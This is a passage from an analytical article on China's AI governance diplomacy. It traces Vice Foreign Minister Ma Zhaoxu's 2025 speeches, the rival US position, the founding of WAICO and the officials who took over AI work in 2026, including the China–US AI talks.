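*Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reduces all this to "peaceful utilization and security and controllability". It omits autonomous weapons, the arms race and terrorism. It also omits Ma's sharpest remarks on trade, in which he urged countries to reject "decoupling" and "high fences around a small yard", and to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security".

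The complaint about "overstretching", or using security as a reason to restrict trade in technology, goes back to China's 2021 paper. The fences and the yard come from "small yard, high fence", a phrase Biden administration officials used for strict controls on a narrow range of sensitive technologies. Ma did not name the United States, but *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes his words as "clearly referencing U.S. export controls". Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry* had made the same connection in 2024 in explaining another ministry official's speech on AI and national security. "Hegemony", which Ma used in his other three speeches, is also Chinese diplomats' usual word for American dominance.

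China accepts some limits on sharing technology too. The Action Plan calls for the open flow of only "non-sensitive technology resources". The two governments therefore disagree about which technologies are sensitive, and Ma did not suggest how to decide.

### The American reply

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke immediately after Ma. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he told the Council. Kratsios argued that too much regulation holds back innovation, encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He described "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. He offered exports of complete American AI systems instead of common rules, so that partners could build sovereign systems of their own. He repeated the rejection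 at a summit in New Delhi the following February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Ma had proposed rules based on broad consensus, not centralised control, and he did not ask for an international body to enforce them. Both men also appealed to national sovereignty, at the Council or elsewhere that year. Their governments disagree over who sets the standards that other countries adopt. CSIS explains that the Trump administration sees growing Chinese influence in international bodies and prefers to spread American standards by selling American technology, while rules made by consensus would dilute US influence. That loss of influence is a more serious objection to Ma's proposals than the charge of centralisation, because China's 2024 resolution had already shown how much support China could gather.

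Ma had called the Council's role "indispensable", but even Russia's representative questioned whether AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states had too many seats.

### The Global Dialogue, 25 September

The UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next day, at a General Assembly meeting. Klare (2025) noted in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that delegates discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI but left out its military uses. The United States stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

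Ma organised his speech around the Global Governance Initiative, a proposal for reforming international institutions that Xi had made earlier that month at a summit in Tianjin. It covers far more than AI. Ma applied its five principles one by one:

- **Sovereign equality:** every country has a right to develop AI and should take part in decisions about it on an equal footing.
- **International rule of law:** countries should uphold the UN Charter, resist the "overstretching" of national security and stop AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony".
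- **Multilateralism:** the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.
- **A people-centred approach:** all countries should share in the benefits of AI.
- **Real actions:** China would carry out the Global Digital Compact and the 2024 resolution.

These principles are about how governments treat one another, and Ma kept to that subject. Under the rule of law, he talked about national security and hegemony rather than the legal duties of companies that build AI. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), he opposed using AI as "a tool to maintain hegemony", a complaint Wang Yi had made at the UN a year before. Ma said nothing about safety, risk or human control, although Guterres had listed "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" among the Dialogue's goals.

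China had proposed an "AI Plus" cooperation initiative two days earlier, and Ma said that the country's capacity-building plan had already improved health care, farming and disaster warning around the world, though he gave no figures. He had made his most measurable promise at the Security Council, where he said that China would provide developing countries with 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy.

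### Equal rights, but few rules

| Theme | 12 May | 26 July | 24 September | 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equal rights, opportunities and rules | Equal benefits for developing countries | A fair, non-discriminatory environment | A right to develop AI for every country |
| Role of the UN | Global standards under UN auspices | Main channel, complemented by WAICO | Central role | Main channel |
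| Aid | Training, finance, joint research | WAICO to help carry out the 2024 resolution | 200 programmes | Training, help with infrastructure |
| Risk and control | Traceable technology under human control | Safety and controllability | Human control, autonomous weapons, arms race, terrorism | Nothing specific |
| Power and trade | "Digital hegemony" | "Hegemonism" and protectionism | "Overstretching", "high fences" | "Overstretching", "hegemony" |

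Ma's emphasis on aid matched what other governments wanted. The UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue's first full session, in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Ma said little in the speeches about how to keep AI under control. He did not say which systems are dangerous enough to need special treatment, what tests they should pass, when a developer should stop, or who would check. He came closest at the Security Council, where he called for ethical norms and "accountability mechanisms", with clear responsibilities for those involved. Diplomatic speeches seldom contain technical thresholds, and Chinese regulators do work on AI risks at home. In September 2026 they issued the third version of a safety framework that classifies these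 risks, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). But in these four speeches Ma did not propose that countries jointly accept any such rules.

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University argues for a stricter WAICO, with binding safety standards, required tests for high-risk AI and monitoring of compliance. Huang draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, and suggests starting with a general treaty and adding obligations as countries agree to them. Huang's proposal would demand much more of members than Ma did when he promised to respect each country's "national conditions", and it would probably put off some of the governments that Ma's version was meant to attract.

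### Partner or rival to the United Nations?

Ma promised in July that WAICO would complement the UN, and on 25 September he looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the Global Dialogue. The Action Plan gives his position some support, since it calls for the early operation of the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel and does not mention WAICO.

Basu also expects WAICO to complement China's work at the UN. He thinks China will use it to build agreement among a smaller group of countries and then coordinate their positions at the UN, which he believes China increasingly thinks it can control. He considers China's aims authoritarian and doubts that developing countries will adopt them wholesale, because many value human rights safeguards as well as Chinese technology.

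Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, see more of a contest. They describe WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University, where Ma gave his May speech. They compared fifteen international AI bodies and agreements, scoring how strongly each stresses certain principles (0, 0.5 or 1), and combined five of the scores:

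orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's Dialogue and scientific panel together scored 0, and the European Union's AI Act scored −2. The formula adds three terms and subtracts two, so a body that fully stressed all five principles would score +1. This makes the scores better for comparing bodies than for finding a neutral point. WAICO did not yet exist, so the team had to judge it by China's stated plans. Even so, the gap between WAICO and the UN bodies matches Ma's speeches, in which he talks much more about sovereignty and development than about rights and safety.

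The two readings are compatible, because China could use WAICO to prepare positions for the UN and still draw attention and members away from the UN. Ma's statements are consistent with both. In July he said that China would use WAICO to gradually form a "broadly agreed global AI governance framework" with common standards. In September he described almost the same task, in almost the same words, as work for countries to do mainly through the UN. WAICO was established in July 2026 as an independent body outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Ma had not explained which standards countries should follow if WAICO's conflicted with the UN's.

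## Ma's work in 2026 and who speaks for China on AI

When WAICO was established in July 2026, other Chinese officials were speaking at the events where Ma had explained China's AI policy a year earlier. Ma's documented work in 2026 was on relations with the United States and the G20.

### The same events, a year later

Ma explained the WAICO proposal at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025). On 18 July 2026, Liu Bin, an assistant minister one grade below Ma, spoke there instead. About 80 countries and international organisations sent high-level representatives, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026).

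The ministry sent a more junior speaker in 2026, although a more senior leader addressed the conference that year. Premier Li Qiang had opened it in 2025, but Xi gave the 2026 keynote, which discussed AI under the headings of development, security, civilisation and governance. Liu mostly repeated Xi's points. He also invited all countries to join WAICO, which he described as a platform for building trust and consensus. Ma had more to explain in 2025 because China had proposed the organisation only that morning.

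Other officials took over from Ma at the capacity-building workshops earlier. Ma opened the one at Tsinghua University in May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, spoke at the opening of the next, at East China Normal University on 20 October, less than a month after Ma's last AI speech in New York. Liu opened another at Peking University in September 2026, with participants from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

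| Date | Event | Speaker for the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Workshop, Shanghai | Ma, by video |
| 12 May 2025 | Workshop, Tsinghua University | Ma |
| 26 July 2025 | High-Level Meeting, Shanghai | Ma |
| 20 October 2025 | Workshop, East China Normal University | Sun |
| 7 July 2026 | Press conference for the Shanghai AI conference | Sun |
| 18 July 2026 | High-Level Meeting, Shanghai | Liu |
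| 21 August 2026 | Convening on AI and Human Development, Xi'an | Sun |
| September 2026 | Workshop, Peking University | Liu |

The new speakers repeated the earlier message. In October 2025 Sun said that AI "should not become a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", which is almost exactly what Ma had told the May workshop. He also repeated Ma's themes of openness, fairness and joint governance, according to *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

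Liu was blunter at Peking University, where he warned that conflicts would intensify if the world let "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI resources. He also said that capacity building should help developing countries acquire the "underlying capabilities for autonomous development" rather than simply give them things. That partly answers the suspicion that China trains foreign officials to win customers for its companies. But a week of discussions and site visits can do little to make a country technologically independent, so how convincing that answer is depends on what China provides afterwards.

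### The Coordinator for AI Affairs

Sun had the title of coordinator by October 2025 and may have held it for some time before then. The ministry does not appear to have published the date it created the post or a list of its duties. As head of the Department of Arms Control, Sun is junior to both Liu and Ma.

On 7 July 2026 he answered reporters' questions about the coming Shanghai conference and said he hoped governments would use it to "build consensus on governance", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). In August he welcomed the UN's Amina Mohammed to a meeting in Xi'an on behalf of the ministry. His title, coordinator, suggests that his job also includes bringing together the work of different departments. That would be useful because the ministry's arms control department files the AI documents, but its department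 for North America and Oceania led the 2024 talks with Washington.

Sun's Xi'an speech, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), follows the four headings of Xi's keynote. Under security, Sun said that worries about AI had spread widely that year, and that some models "are said to have the capability to attack critical infrastructure". He asked countries to work together against abuse and malicious use, and cited China's rules for generative AI, its safety framework and the AI legislation it was preparing. Under civilisation, he said that AI should not reflect the culture of only one region, and that China was helping other countries to develop models in their own languages.

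Sun was more specific about danger than Ma had been at the launch of the Global Dialogue. He called for "universally accepted international rules" with the UN as the main channel, which had also been Ma's position. But he did not propose a test for all countries to apply to such models, or a limit on what developers may release.

### Signing up members for WAICO

Liu also helped bring countries into the new organisation. On 31 July 2026 he met representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam and watched them sign the agreement establishing WAICO. The ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day, and Dominica's ambassador had signed the day before, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). It is unclear whether these eight are among the 29 countries that Caixin Global counted as founders.

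Brunei and Togo sent their ministers responsible for digital affairs. The other six governments signed through their diplomats in China, a routine way to conclude an agreement. WAICO attracted governments from several regions, but the signatures don't show how much money or authority those governments will give it.

China was still recruiting countries on 26 October, when Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, said that more were welcome to join, according to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). He was answering a question about a progress report on China's capacity-building plan. The report had been released at a forum on global governance in Xiongan, a new city in Hebei province. Guo called AI a "litmus test" for the global governance system, much as Sun had in Xi'an.

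### Ma in Washington and Atlanta

Ma visited the United States on 22 and 23 July at the American government's invitation and held consultations with Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State. He also met Ivan Kanapathy, the senior director for Asia at the National Security Council, Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary of War for Policy, and members of both houses of Congress.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Visits the United States* (2026) describes Ma's talks as being about carrying out what Xi and Donald Trump had agreed and building a relationship of "strategic stability". It does not mention AI, but it is only a paragraph long, and short summaries of such meetings leave a lot out.

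The ministry published more about Ma's remarks at the G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October. Its account, republished by the Chinese news site TMTPost as *外交部副部长马朝旭出席二十国集团外长会*, covers security, energy and supply chains, and says Ma explained China's position on the Middle East and Ukraine. He promoted Xi's Global Security Initiative, a set of principles that favours dialogue over confrontation and partnership over alliances. He also supported G20 cooperation on affordable energy and the shift to cleaner sources.

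AI does not appear in this account either. Ma came closest to the subject when he discussed trade, objecting to governments treating economic questions as security questions and using "fair competition" as a cover for protectionism. The first objection resembled his 2025 remarks on AI and "overstretching" national security.

The agenda of the G20 foreign ministers' meeting left little room for AI. Xu's Xinhua report, *二十国集团外长会未就地缘和经济安全问题达成共识* (2026), describes deep divisions over Ukraine, the conflict between the United States and Iran, and American tariffs. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio chaired the meeting, which ended without a joint communiqué.

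Ma has no known speech or article on AI from 2026.

### Who handles AI with the United States

When China and the United States resumed talks on AI, they made the subject part of their trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a Chinese delegation that met Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, in New York. They discussed AI along with trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Ma might have been expected to take part in the AI talks because he had worked on relations with Washington since 2023.

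China's commerce ministry announced the result. Its spokesman called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The two countries had already held AI talks in 2024, when the foreign ministry led China's side. China has since moved the subject to a vice-premier who could bargain over AI and tariffs together.

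Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. The White House announced the arrangement as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

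Bessent was still speaking for the American side on 10 November, when he said that Trump and Xi's planned meeting in Shenzhen during that month's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

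In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a state-media commentary, unnamed Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The commentary suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a serious risk, then decide which incidents to report and how quickly. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, after the summit, still listed the next round as scheduled for that month. It did not indicate whether the round had taken place or who led the Chinese team.

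None of these accounts mentions Ma. News reports of such talks often name only the people in charge, so foreign ministry officials may have attended the talks in New York. Ma could also have helped prepare the agreement on his July trip, two months before Xi's visit, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

The foreign ministry was still responsible for explaining the talks to other countries. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether dialogue between China and the United States was enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

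Wang Yi wanted more from the bilateral talks. On 23 October he told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). This aim is hard to reconcile with the equal say that Ma had promised developing countries. If the two strongest AI powers agree on standards first, other governments at the UN may have little left to decide.

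The ministry's spokespeople also answered questions about AI. When American technology leaders called for slower AI development in September, Guo said that China would strengthen safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control", Xinhua reported, but he did not endorse a slowdown. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", according to Yicai's Chinese-language report *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Her phrase is close to the wording of Xi's 2023 initiative.

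### Why Ma stopped giving the speeches

No known document records a transfer of responsibility for AI from Ma to Liu or Sun. Scheduling conflicts could explain one of Ma's absences, but not easily all of them. His Washington trip began four days after the Shanghai meeting, so the two did not overlap, although he may have been busy preparing for the trip. Liu or Sun spoke at all five of the later events in the table, over almost a year.

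A new division of labour is more likely. If Liu now has the fields Ma had as assistant minister, including arms control, he would have taken on AI with them, as Ma seems to have done. This is a guess without a list of Liu's duties. Even if it is right, Ma may still supervise the work as executive vice minister.

The work had also changed. In July 2025 China was asking governments to consider a new organisation, and a former UN ambassador was a natural choice to make the case. A year later it needed officials to run workshops and collect signatures. Senior diplomats also had to give more attention to relations with Washington. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, and planned two more meetings before the end of the year.

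Ma does not seem to have lost standing. He represented China at a meeting of foreign ministers in October, and the ministry still called him a vice minister in its account. By early December, there was no sign that he had changed jobs.
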